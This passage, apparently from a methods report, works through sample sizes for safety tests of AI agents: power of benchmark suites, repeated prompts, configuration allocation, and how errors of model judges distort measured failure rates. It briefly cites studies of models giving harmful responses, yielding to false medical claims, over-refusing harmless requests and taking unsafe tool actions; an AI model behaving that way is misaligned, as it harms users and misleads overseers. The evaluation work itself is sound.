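These are the smallest suite, the largest and the two best-known adversarial ones. None of the eight suites reaches 80% power. The figures come from one-sided tests, which look for a change in only one direction and need fewer samples. With a two-sided test, the power of the largest suite would be about 47%. According to Kaur, 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one. The two-proportion formula also gives 4,670, which corresponds to 70 expected failures across the two models, consistent with the rule about counting failures.

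The audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, and acknowledges that the suites test different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that check for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power.

Kaur also distinguishes comparing two models from putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, which is much easier. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 prompts in a suite, so passing them all is good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. A suite can therefore be large enough to certify one model but far too small to show that the next version is safer. Factorial experiments always involve comparisons, so they need the larger samples.

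Many informal safety tests use about 100 samples for each version of a prompt. If one version has a 1% failure rate, the two-proportion formula gives a minimum detectable rate of about 10% for the other. The formula's normal approximation is barely adequate when the safer version has only one expected failure, but Fisher's exact test gives a fairly similar result, detecting a rise from 1% to 10% about 77% of the time. If the rate only doubled to 2%, the expected counts would be one failure for the safer version and two for the other.

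## Dividing the samples among configurations, prompts and repeats

The developer can use 7,000 samples to test more configurations, more prompts (the texts that give the agent its tasks) or more repeats of the same prompt. Sixteen configurations with 438 samples each cost about as much to run as 128 configurations with 55 each. The 438 samples could come from 438 different prompts run once each or from about 44 prompts run ten times each.

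If the samples are independent and only main effects matter, this choice does not affect precision, because every main effect still compares 3,500 samples with 3,500 others. Samples are independent when each uses a new prompt drawn at random from the same pool. Even if prompts differ greatly in how often they cause failures, a single run on a randomly drawn prompt fails with probability p, so the variance p(1 − p) already includes those differences.

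The number of configurations starts to matter when they differ in ways the model omits. Suppose each configuration's failure rate departs from what the main effects predict by a random amount with standard deviation τ, perhaps because a tool times out more often in one build than in another. A main effect compares the average of half the N configurations with the average of the other half, so these departures add 4τ²/N to its variance. Extra samples in the same configurations do nothing to reduce that term. If τ is 0.3 percentage points, the developer's power to detect a doubling of the failure rate is:

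| Configurations | Samples in each | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 438 | 0.28 | 66% |
| 32 | 219 | 0.26 | 73% |
| 128 | 55 | 0.24 | 78% |

These figures are for an analysis that accounts for the departures. If the developer ran 16 configurations and ignored the departures, a factor with no effect would appear significant about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

More configurations protect against faulty builds and against interactions that a smaller fraction would alias with main effects, but they take more work to build and check.

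### Repeats of the same prompt

Two samples from the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the correlation between the outcomes of two samples from the same cluster, here the same prompt. At ρ = 0 a repeat is as informative as a new prompt, and at ρ = 1 a repeat always gives the same outcome as the first sample.

To see what this does to precision, suppose the developer runs one prompt m times. Each outcome has variance σ², and each pair of outcomes has covariance ρσ². The sum of the outcomes includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

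(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent samples would have variance σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance.

In Kaur's example, ten samples per prompt and ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If the developer's 7,000 samples came from 700 prompts run ten times each, they would carry as much information as about 3,700 independent samples, and the power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to about 53%. With 25 samples per prompt and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4.

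For rare failures, ρ is close to the chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again on a rerun. The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p). If one prompt in ten fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is 1% and ρ is 0.09. The developer can estimate ρ with fairly few samples by rerunning only the prompts that failed in a pilot. Rerunning three failed prompts 20 times each takes 60 samples, although three prompts give only a rough estimate.

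Now suppose that 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The average failure rate is still 1%, but every rerun repeats the first result, so ρ = 1 and the design effect equals m. With 700 prompts run ten times each, the developer would count about 70 failures, apparently enough to detect a doubling. But those failures would all come from about seven prompts, and nine of every ten runs would add no information.

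Even a modest correlation between runs of the same prompt limits how much information repeats can add. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's preferences between model answers, points out that if all the observations belong to one cluster, the number required becomes infinite as the target effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation within the cluster. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred runs of one prompt are equivalent to 9.2 independent samples, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than ten.

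A cluster can also be larger than one prompt. Kaur notes that benchmark writers often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so related prompts tend to fail together. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studies models that yield to users' false medical claims, 48 items share each medical question. With clusters of that size, a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance (1 + 47 × 0.02 = 1.94). If the developer writes 7,000 prompts by filling in 70 templates, the relevant clusters are the 70 templates.

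The design effect corrects variances, and Kaur regards it as only a rough guide to probabilities such as the chance of seeing no failures. Suppose 30 prompts are run ten times each, with a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1. If the 300 samples were independent, the chance of no failures would be 5%. Dividing the sample size by the design effect raises this to 20%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, gives 12%. A clean result from clustered samples is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one from the same number of independent samples, but in this example the design effect overstates the difference.

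### Intraclass correlations in language models

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between runs of the same problem, for programming. The study gave 99 recent LeetCode problems to 16 models, using two prompt templates and five runs per template, and an online judge marked each program as accepted or not. Across models, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, repeats could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% compared with a single run.

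The intraclass correlation was much lower, at 0.258, in *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), which tested whether models with web search name a particular person when users ask for an estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, giving 20 responses per prompt. Even with the lower correlation, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

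Clustering is negligible when people rarely reuse prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors for human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own questions.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divides each source of variance by the number of times the design samples it. More test items reduce the variance due to items, and more wordings reduce the variance due to wording, but repeats reduce only the noise left within a fixed set-up. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then more wordings. Messing also analysed 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate,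 where repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. But those repeats rescored the same responses, so this result is little help in estimating how often a model would fail if it answered again.

Most of these measurements concern accuracy or annotation, and none gives a value of ρ for unsafe actions that occur in 1% of samples. The high values for programming partly reflect a benchmark in which most problems are either easy or very hard for a given model. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), and they leave open whether their findings hold at higher temperatures. The developer should therefore measure ρ in a pilot instead of taking a value from these studies. Assuming 0.1 is convenient for planning, but the true value could be several times higher.

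Differences between prompts count as error only if the conclusion is meant to apply to new prompts. If the developer cares only about the prompts in the test, repeats are useful, because the only remaining uncertainty is how the model's response to each prompt varies from run to run. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems tested. A safety test usually has to support claims about tasks that users have not yet set, so it needs the wider interval, which includes differences between prompts.

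New prompts may also cost more than new runs. If obtaining a prompt costs c_p and running it once costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per prompt is equivalent to:

R = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c_p/c_g)]

When prompts are free, each should run only once. If writing and checking an agent task costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per task is 9.5 at ρ = 0.1 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.5. The exact number matters little. In the programming study, five runs per problem were optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If problems had cost a tenth of that, using five runs would have made the interval only 9% wider than using the optimal number.

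### Failing prompts and failing responses

When each prompt is repeated, a failure rate can mean either the share of responses that fail or the share of prompts that produce at least one failure. Readers can easily confuse the two, as with a figure from the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which it gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. News coverage such as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* repeated the figure of four out of 328.

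Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. The per-prompt rate is 4/328, or 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so the per-response rate is unknown. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate could be from 4/1,640 (0.24%) to 20/1,640 (1.2%). According to the card, the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, which suggests that the responses to that prompt were strongly correlated.

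The per-prompt rate, meaning the share of prompts that fail at least once, also depends on the number of runs per prompt. If 10% of prompts fail in 10% of their runs and the rest never fail, the per-response rate is 1%, but 4.1% of prompts fail at least once in five runs and 6.5% in ten. Two configurations with different numbers of runs per prompt would therefore have different per-prompt rates even if the agent behaved identically in both. Counting prompts can also make a factor's effect look smaller. If a factor doubles the failure rate of the vulnerable prompts from 10% to 20%, the share of them that fail at least once in five runs rises from 41% to 67%, a ratio of only 1.6. The developer should estimate the per-response rate and use the prompts only to calculate its uncertainty.

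### Nested and crossed prompts

So far, each prompt has been run in only one configuration, so prompts are nested within configurations. A configuration that happens to receive many dangerous prompts will look unsafe. The developer can instead cross prompts with configurations by running every prompt in all 16. A dangerous prompt then raises the failure rate at both levels of every factor, and its contribution cancels when the developer subtracts one level from the other.

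Żatuchin's study contains both arrangements. Every model received the same 120 prompts, so the gap between Grok, which named a person in 38.0% of responses, and Gemini, at 9.3%, cannot come from differences between prompts. Each prompt asked about only one trade, so the gap between estate agents (35.4%) and insurance brokers (9.1%) could come from such differences. Applying the design effect of 5.90 to both comparisons would greatly overstate the uncertainty in the comparison between models.

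Crossing cannot cancel differences in how prompts respond to a factor. Let d be a factor's effect on one prompt, meaning the difference between that prompt's failure rates at the two levels. With P crossed prompts and T samples in total, the estimated main effect has a variance of approximately:

Var(d)/P + 4 × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/T

When failures are rare, a factor more plausibly doubles each prompt's failure rate than adds the same amount to every rate, since most prompts hardly ever fail at either level. Doubling makes d large for dangerous prompts and nearly zero for the rest. If the factor did add the same amount to every rate, Var(d) would be zero and the variance would be slightly smaller than with independent samples.

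The table compares five ways to divide 7,000 samples under that assumption, with ρ = 0.1. The relative variance is the variance of the estimated rate difference divided by the variance it would have if the samples were independent.

| Plan | Prompts | Relative variance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt for every sample | 7,000 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Nested, ten runs in one configuration | 700 | 1.9 | 53% |
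| Nested, 16 runs in one configuration | 438 | 2.5 | 43% |
| Crossed, one run in each of 16 configurations | 438 | 1.07 | 78% |
| Paired, one run in each of two mirror-image configurations | 3,500 | 0.91 | 84% |

With the same 438 prompts, crossing them with the configurations raises the power from 43% to 78%. The usual formula gives a design effect of 2.5 for both plans, because both take 16 samples from each prompt.

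In the developer's design, reversing every sign in one of the 16 configurations gives another of the 16, so they form eight mirror-image pairs, such as 1 and 16, or 2 and 15. The paired plan runs a prompt in both members of a pair, which tests it at both levels of all seven factors with only two samples. One prompt's results are not enough to identify which factor made the difference, but the results from all eight pairs together are. However, two-factor interactions have the same sign in both members of a pair, so differences between prompts do not cancel out of the interaction estimates.

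More prompts are especially useful when the factor affects only a small share of them. Suppose that 0.67% of prompts always fail, another 0.67% fail only when the operator instruction is silent, and the rest never fail. The crossed plan, with 438 prompts, would contain about three responsive prompts. It would record about 47 failures with the silent instruction and 23 without it, but the whole difference would come from those three prompts. A sign test on them, which asks how often three prompts would all change in the same direction by chance, gives a p-value of 0.25, and more repeats could not lower it. The paired plan would contain about 23 responsive prompts, and the same test would give a p-value below 0.001.

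The language comparison in Żatuchin's study shows the same limit in real data. On nine matched pairs of translated prompts, models named a person in 36.7% of responses to the English version and 15.6% of responses to the local-language version. Each percentage comes from 180 responses. If those responses were independent, the p-value would be far below 0.001, but accounting for the small number of prompts raises it to 0.074.

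Researchers who cross their prompts therefore need the correlation between differences. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), ρ is the share of the variance in paired differences that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. For a reasonably large number of tasks, n, the paper also gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' differences. It applies the formula after the experiment, but a developer could use it for planning by estimating s from a pilot. For rare failures the pilot would have to be large, because most of the differences would be zero.

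It is not always possible to run every prompt in every configuration. A task about deleting files may make no sense with read-only tools, and a long agent task may cost too much to run 16 times. Prompts that make sense only at some levels have to stay nested within those levels, and the developer should then spread each kind of task evenly over the configurations that can use it. The analysis also has to account for which prompt produced each result. One option is a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, has applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

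### Unequal numbers of samples per configuration

All these plans give every configuration the same number of samples. An unequal split could in principle be better, because samples from some configurations carry more information than others. In a logistic regression, one sample from a configuration with failure rate p carries information p(1 − p) about the log odds of failure, which is almost equal to p when failures are rare. A sample from a configuration with a 2% failure rate is therefore about four times as informative as one from a configuration with a 0.5% rate.

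A common way to use this information is to choose a D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix and so makes the joint confidence region for all the model's coefficients as small as possible. For two factors and no interaction, Mandal and colleagues proved that equal allocation is at most 5.5% less efficient than the D-optimal design, with one exception. The exception occurs when one configuration carries so little information that the reciprocal of its information is at least the sum of the reciprocals for the other three. The D-optimal design then gives that configuration no samples, and equal allocation can be up to 25% less efficient.

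The exception does not quite apply to the two-by-two example with operator instruction and goal conflict, where failure rates run from 0.40% to 1.87%. The reciprocal for the safest configuration is 251, less than the other three combined (289), so equal allocation loses at most 5.5%. Mandal and colleagues advise against dropping a configuration in practice just because its assumed failure rate makes it uninformative.

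With more factors, equal allocation can lose more efficiency. Yang, Mandal and Majumdar (2011), in *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, simulated four-factor experiments, drawing 1,000 sets of coefficients from each of several ranges. When each factor's effect could go in either direction, with coefficients between −1 and 1, equal allocation lost less than 35% in 99% of cases, and none of the designs optimised for a particular set of coefficients did better. When the effects were large and their directions known, that limit rose to 50%, and a design that used the known directions reduced it to 30%.

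Yang and colleagues therefore recommend equal allocation when the experimenter has no idea which level of each factor is worse. Otherwise they prefer an EW D-optimal design, which replaces each configuration's unknown information with its expected value under the experimenter's prior beliefs. They illustrate it with a study that tested how four factors affect odour in plastics made from algae, using eight configurations with five runs each. Given only the likely direction of three effects, their method spread the 40 runs over 13 configurations and reduced the average loss of efficiency from 52% to 33%.

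The developer can probably guess the direction of some effects too, since a silent instruction is unlikely to make the agent safer. But the large effects in these simulations are extremely large. With levels coded as −1 and +1, coefficients of 1 and 3 correspond to odds ratios of about 7 and 400. Doubling the failure rate corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.35.

Fractional designs need the same caution. Yang and colleagues found that the standard fractions are close to optimal when effects are small but often inefficient when they are large. When only one of three factors has an effect, the standard half-fraction is the best choice of four configurations for any odds ratio up to 4, whatever the base rate. At a failure rate of 1%, the limit is only slightly higher than 4. The developer's doubling is well below this limit, but the odds ratio of 11 that Lumen-bench reported for a neutral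 prompt is above it.

### Rate differences and log rates favour opposite allocations

D-optimality is a criterion for how precisely a design estimates all the coefficients jointly. A developer who wants the most precise estimate of a single effect must first decide whether to measure it as a difference or as a ratio.

Suppose two configurations have small failure rates p₁ and p₂ and receive n₁ and n₂ samples. The variance of the rate difference is approximately p₁/n₁ + p₂/n₂. Adding one sample to configuration i reduces this variance by about pᵢ/nᵢ². For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is lowest when these reductions are equal, so p₁/n₁² = p₂/n₂² and n is proportional to √p. The configuration with the higher failure rate gets more samples because its failure count varies more.

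The variance of the log rate ratio is approximately 1/(n₁p₁) + 1/(n₂p₂). An extra sample in configuration i reduces it by about 1/(nᵢ²pᵢ). For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is smallest when these reductions are equal, which makes nᵢ proportional to 1/√pᵢ. The safer configuration gets more samples because it produces fewer failures per sample, so its estimated rate would have a larger relative error if the samples were split equally.

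For failure rates of 0.67% and 1.33%, the best split gives the group with the lower rate 41% of the samples for estimating the difference between the rates, and 59% for estimating their ratio. Compared with equal allocation, either split lowers the variance by about 3% if the developer analyses the data on the scale the split was chosen for, and raises it by about 9% on the other scale. Both effects are larger when the rates differ more. For rates of 0.2% and 1.8%, the right split lowers the variance by 20% and the wrong one raises it by 87%.

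The √p rule extends to all 16 configurations. If the developer estimates each main effect by averaging the configurations' failure rates with equal weight, every effect has the same variance, proportional to the sum of p/n over the configurations, so one allocation is best for all seven main effects. But with unequal sample sizes, the developer can't just pool the failures at each level of a factor, because the samples at its two levels would then contain different mixtures of the other factors.

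D-optimal designs usually give fewer samples to the safest configurations, the opposite of the 1/√p rule, even though logistic regression also works on a log scale. This is because a main-effects model can be used to estimate a safe configuration's failure rate from samples of other configurations, where failures are more common. The 1/√p rule assumes that each rate is estimated only from its own configuration's samples. If the main-effects model is wrong, a D-optimal design has few samples from the configurations that would reveal the error.

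For a first experiment on rare failures, equal allocation seems better than an optimal design, although Dorta-Guerra and colleagues reject standard factorials for binary outcomes and see no alternative to optimal design theory. Unequal allocation can gain little unless failure rates differ several-fold. The developer also doesn't know each configuration's rate before the experiment, and a pilot with three failures is not enough to rank 16 configurations.

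### A procedure for dividing the budget

1. Decide whether the conclusion should cover new prompts or only the ones in the test. For new prompts, treat the prompt (or the template behind it) as the unit that limits precision.
2. Begin with the smallest set of configurations that separates the important effects, which is 16 for the developer. Add more if builds are hard to keep identical or if an interaction among three or more factors seems plausible.
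3. Run a pilot with one sample per prompt, then rerun the prompts that failed. The share of reruns that fail is a rough estimate of ρ.
4. Cross the prompts with the configurations wherever the tasks allow it. If prompts are plentiful, run each one in a mirror-image pair of configurations, which takes 3,500 prompts for 7,000 samples. If they are scarce, run each one in all 16, which takes 438.
5. Add repeats only when new prompts run out or cost much more than new runs. With only 50 prompts, all crossed, unlimited repeats would still leave a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points on the rate difference (at ρ = 0.1, for a factor that doubles each prompt's failure rate).
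6. If prompts have to be nested, multiply the required total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten runs per prompt and ρ = 0.1, the developer's 7,000 samples become 13,300.
7. Give every configuration the same number of samples, unless earlier data show that failure rates differ several-fold and the scale of the analysis is already fixed.
8. Record the prompt, template, configuration and repeat number of every sample.

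## How judge errors change the required sample

The sample sizes so far assume that every label is correct. In most experiments of this kind, another language model judges whether each sample contains a failure. This judge misses some real failures and flags some samples that contain none. When failures are rare, these false alarms increase the required sample size far more than the misses do.

### From the true failure rate to the observed one

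Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a sample that is a failure. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a sample that is not, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share Se of the failures and a share 1 − Sp of everything else. The observed failure rate is therefore:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation for accuracy scores and point out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones.

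Suppose the developer's judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of safe samples. The true rates of 0.67% and 1.33% become observed rates of 1.66% and 2.32%, and the rate ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.4. Among 7,000 samples, about 70 flags are real and 69 are false. The difference between the two levels is almost unchanged at 0.66 percentage points, but its variance roughly doubles because there are twice as many flags. Power falls from 80% to 51%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 14,000 samples in total.

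At lower failure rates, the same judge is much more expensive:

| Average true failure rate | Perfect judge | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,990 | 7,690 | 14,100 |
| 0.1% | 70,600 | 141,000 | 783,000 |
| 0.01% | 706,000 | 7.8 million | 72 million |

As a rough rule, false positives multiply the required sample by 1 + f/p, where f is the false-positive rate and p is the average failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a 1% false-positive rate makes the required sample about 11 times as large.

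Missed failures increase the required sample much less than false alarms do. If a judge misses 20% of failures but raises no false alarms, the rate ratio stays at 2 and the developer needs 25% more samples. If it misses half of all failures, the developer needs about 14,000 samples, the same number as with a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of non-failures.

Geneticists have the same problem when they compare people with and without a diagnosis of a disease. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005) calculated in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* that, for a disease affecting 2% of the population, wrongly diagnosing 1% of healthy people raises the required number of cases from 486 to 921. Missing some of the people who have the disease made almost no difference. That second result is too optimistic for the developer, because a genetic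 study can recruit a fixed number of diagnosed patients, whereas every failure the judge misses reduces the developer's count.

### Errors that are equal at every level

If the judge is equally accurate at both levels of a factor, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

q₂ − q₁ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₂ − p₁)

The term Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same in every condition, its errors shrink a difference in failure rates but cannot create or reverse one. A factor with no effect still appears significant only 5% of the time.

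Interactions on the ratio scale are an exception, because false positives can create an apparent interaction where none exists. In the two-by-two example with operator instruction and goal conflict, the silent instruction doubles the true failure rate both with and without goal conflict. With 1% false positives, the observed ratios are 1.28 without goal conflict and 1.48 with it, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags where real failures are rarer. On the difference scale, the false positives don't create an interaction, because they shrink every rate difference by the same 1%.

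Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated test errors that were equal or unequal between groups, for vaccines that cut the odds of infection by 80% or 90%. When the test had perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the median odds ratio was within 3% of the truth. At 99% specificity, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was, with odds ratios 8% to 38% too high. When specificity was perfect but sensitivity differed between the groups, the vaccine could look more or less effective than it was, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity.

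### Errors that differ between levels

Unequal judge error rates are more dangerous because they can make a harmless factor look harmful. Suppose filler text has no effect on the agent, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe samples without it and 1.5% with it. At a true failure rate of 1%, the observed rates are 1.5% and 2.5%. An experiment with 7,000 samples would falsely show that filler text is harmful about 84% of the time, and one with 14,000 would about 99% of the time.

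Memory of earlier tasks, the developer's factor D, has produced a real case. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, compared office assistants with and without memory and checked the judge against human labels:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 83 of 855 (9.7%) | 177 of 855 (20.7%) |
| Flagged by the judge | 114 of 855 (13.3%) | 287 of 855 (33.6%) |
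| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

Memory made the assistants less safe by 11 percentage points, but the judge's labels put the effect at 20 points. The judge agreed with the human labels on about 91% of responses overall, but readers can't see this overestimate from that agreement rate alone.

A factor can also change the judge's labels by changing the style of the responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process audio, people checked 500 of the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave harmless related information, such as why the request was dangerous.

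An operator instruction that forbids unsafe calls would probably produce more responses like these. Suppose it halves the true failure rate from 1.33% to 0.67%, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe samples under this instruction and only 0.3% when the instruction doesn't mention unsafe calls. The observed rates are then 1.66% and 1.63%, so the instruction appears to have no benefit. *SARSteer* describes its failure rates as upper bounds because the judge errs towards caution. That is reasonable for a single rate, but upper bounds on two rates can't be used to estimate the difference between them.

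The effect of style depends on the judge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues found in *Style Over Substance* (2026) that added text that left the response itself unchanged barely affected most of the eight judges they tested. On the vulnerable judges, a change of tone alone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts, twice the failure rate of the developer's agent. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), small changes of style caused a judge to miss up to 24 percentage points more of the unsafe responses.

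### How the judge's prompt changes the result

The judge's instructions are another source of error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, studied them in a factorial experiment that varied the prompt's structure (claim-by-claim assessment or a single overall verdict) and its framing (casting the judge as an experienced safety expert or stating the task neutrally). Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied the 12 prompts to six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, producing 28,812 judgements.

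The measured rate of harmful responses from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Wordings with the same structure and framing differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. The two planned factors had much smaller effects. The average rate was 13.6% with overall verdicts and 10.7% with claim-by-claim assessment, while neutral framing averaged 12.9% and the expert persona 11.4%.

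Zhang compares these averages with the largest gaps between wordings, which exaggerates the contrast, but averaging the wordings in the same way gives the same conclusion. Across all models and conditions, the rate is 8.4% with the second set of wordings and 17.0% with the third, a gap about three times as large as the effect of structure.

The study has no human labels, so it shows that the prompts give different results but not which prompt is right. Much of the difference comes from copyright requests, where the rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in the other categories. Unsafe tool calls are probably less open to interpretation than paraphrased song lyrics, but even a one-point shift would double the developer's observed failure rate.

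Even with a fixed judge prompt, a comparison between configurations can be biased if the prompt's wording shifts their rates by different amounts. Zhang found that switching from claim-by-claim assessment to overall verdicts raised the average rate for DeepSeek V3 but lowered it for MiniMax M2. Responses from different configurations of one agent may differ less than responses from different models, but the developer should check whether the wording shifts their rates equally.

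Newer judges may be less sensitive to wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested judges on rewrites of a safety policy, which three human annotators had certified as equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed between identical reruns. The one frontier model tested, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, but 6.3% of its verdict pairs from identical reruns disagreed. Half the items in the main dataset were deliberately ambiguous, so disagreement should be lower on clear-cut tool calls.

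Changes to the judge during an experiment can be much worse. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the pass rate on a factual-accuracy check at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, fell from 97% to 11% in one day after a vendor upgraded the judge model. If the developer judged configurations 1 to 8 before such an upgrade and 9 to 16 after it, the upgrade would look like a very large effect of factor D. It is safer to collect all the samples first, then judge them in random order with one fixed version of the judge model and prompt.

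### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

A rule can sometimes replace the judge. To test agents with file access, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings in credential files and counted a violation whenever one appeared in an agent's replies, saved files or tool-call log. The developer could similarly check the log for deletions of files that the task did not mention.

If the experiment needs a model as judge, human review of every flagged sample is usually the best use of labour. With 7,000 samples and a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers read about 139 flagged samples and discard the 69 false alarms. This takes less than 12 hours at five minutes per sample and avoids collecting another 7,000 samples. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 780 reviews avoid the need for more than 700,000 extra samples.

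Reviewers should not know which configuration produced a sample, but they need to see everything the agent did. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of agents that handle bank customers' requests, the first coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's workflow had already run. As a result, human reviewers gave nine wrong labels, all at one level of the factor under study. The first version of the judge's prompt left out the same check.

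Reviewers also need a written definition of failure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges detect when an answer adopts a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were actually false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had flagged a real error other than adopting the planted claim.

Reviewing the judge's flags does not recover the failures it missed. If the judge's sensitivity differs between levels, the rate ratio after review is still the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two sensitivities. With 90% sensitivity at the safer level and 70% at the riskier one, a true ratio of 2 becomes 1.56.

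Random audits of unflagged samples are a weak check for missed failures when failures are rare. If an audit of 300 samples finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed failures is still about 1%. Among the developer's 6,861 unflagged samples, that allows for about 69 missed failures, as many as the experiment was expected to find. Lowering that limit to seven would require auditing about 3,000 samples without finding a missed failure.

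Sensitivity is easier to measure on known failures. Rohlfs and colleagues built 570 synthetic cases for their 21 judges, and the final versions of the judges caught all of them. Even so, a judge that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true sensitivity as low as 73.5%. Planted failures also tend to be more obvious than natural ones, so testing on them probably overestimates sensitivity. The developer should plant the same failures in transcripts from both levels of each factor to check whether the judge misses more at one level.

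### Correcting the observed rates

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what judges miss in deployed agents, argues that a measured miss rate should correct the reported figure instead of merely appearing beside it. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, which solves the equation for the observed rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

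If the judge has perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity, an observed failure rate of 1.66% implies a true rate of (0.0166 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.67%, which is the true rate at the developer's safer level.

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from samples that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

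Here n is the number of judged samples, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled safe samples and labelled failures. When failures are rare, the term with m₀ dominates. With 7,000 judged samples and 500 labelled safe ones, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.17 if the developer knew the specificity exactly.

The correction removes bias but does not restore power. If the developer applies the same sensitivity and specificity at both levels, the correction divides the difference and its standard error by the same number, so the experiment still needs 14,000 samples. If the errors differ between levels, each level needs its own labels, and keeping the added variance below 10% would take about 35,000 labelled safe samples per level. This is impractical compared with reviewing a few hundred flags.

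Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge beats using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 99% to meet this condition at a failure rate of 1%.

Applying the same correction to groups with different judge errors can be worse than applying none. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

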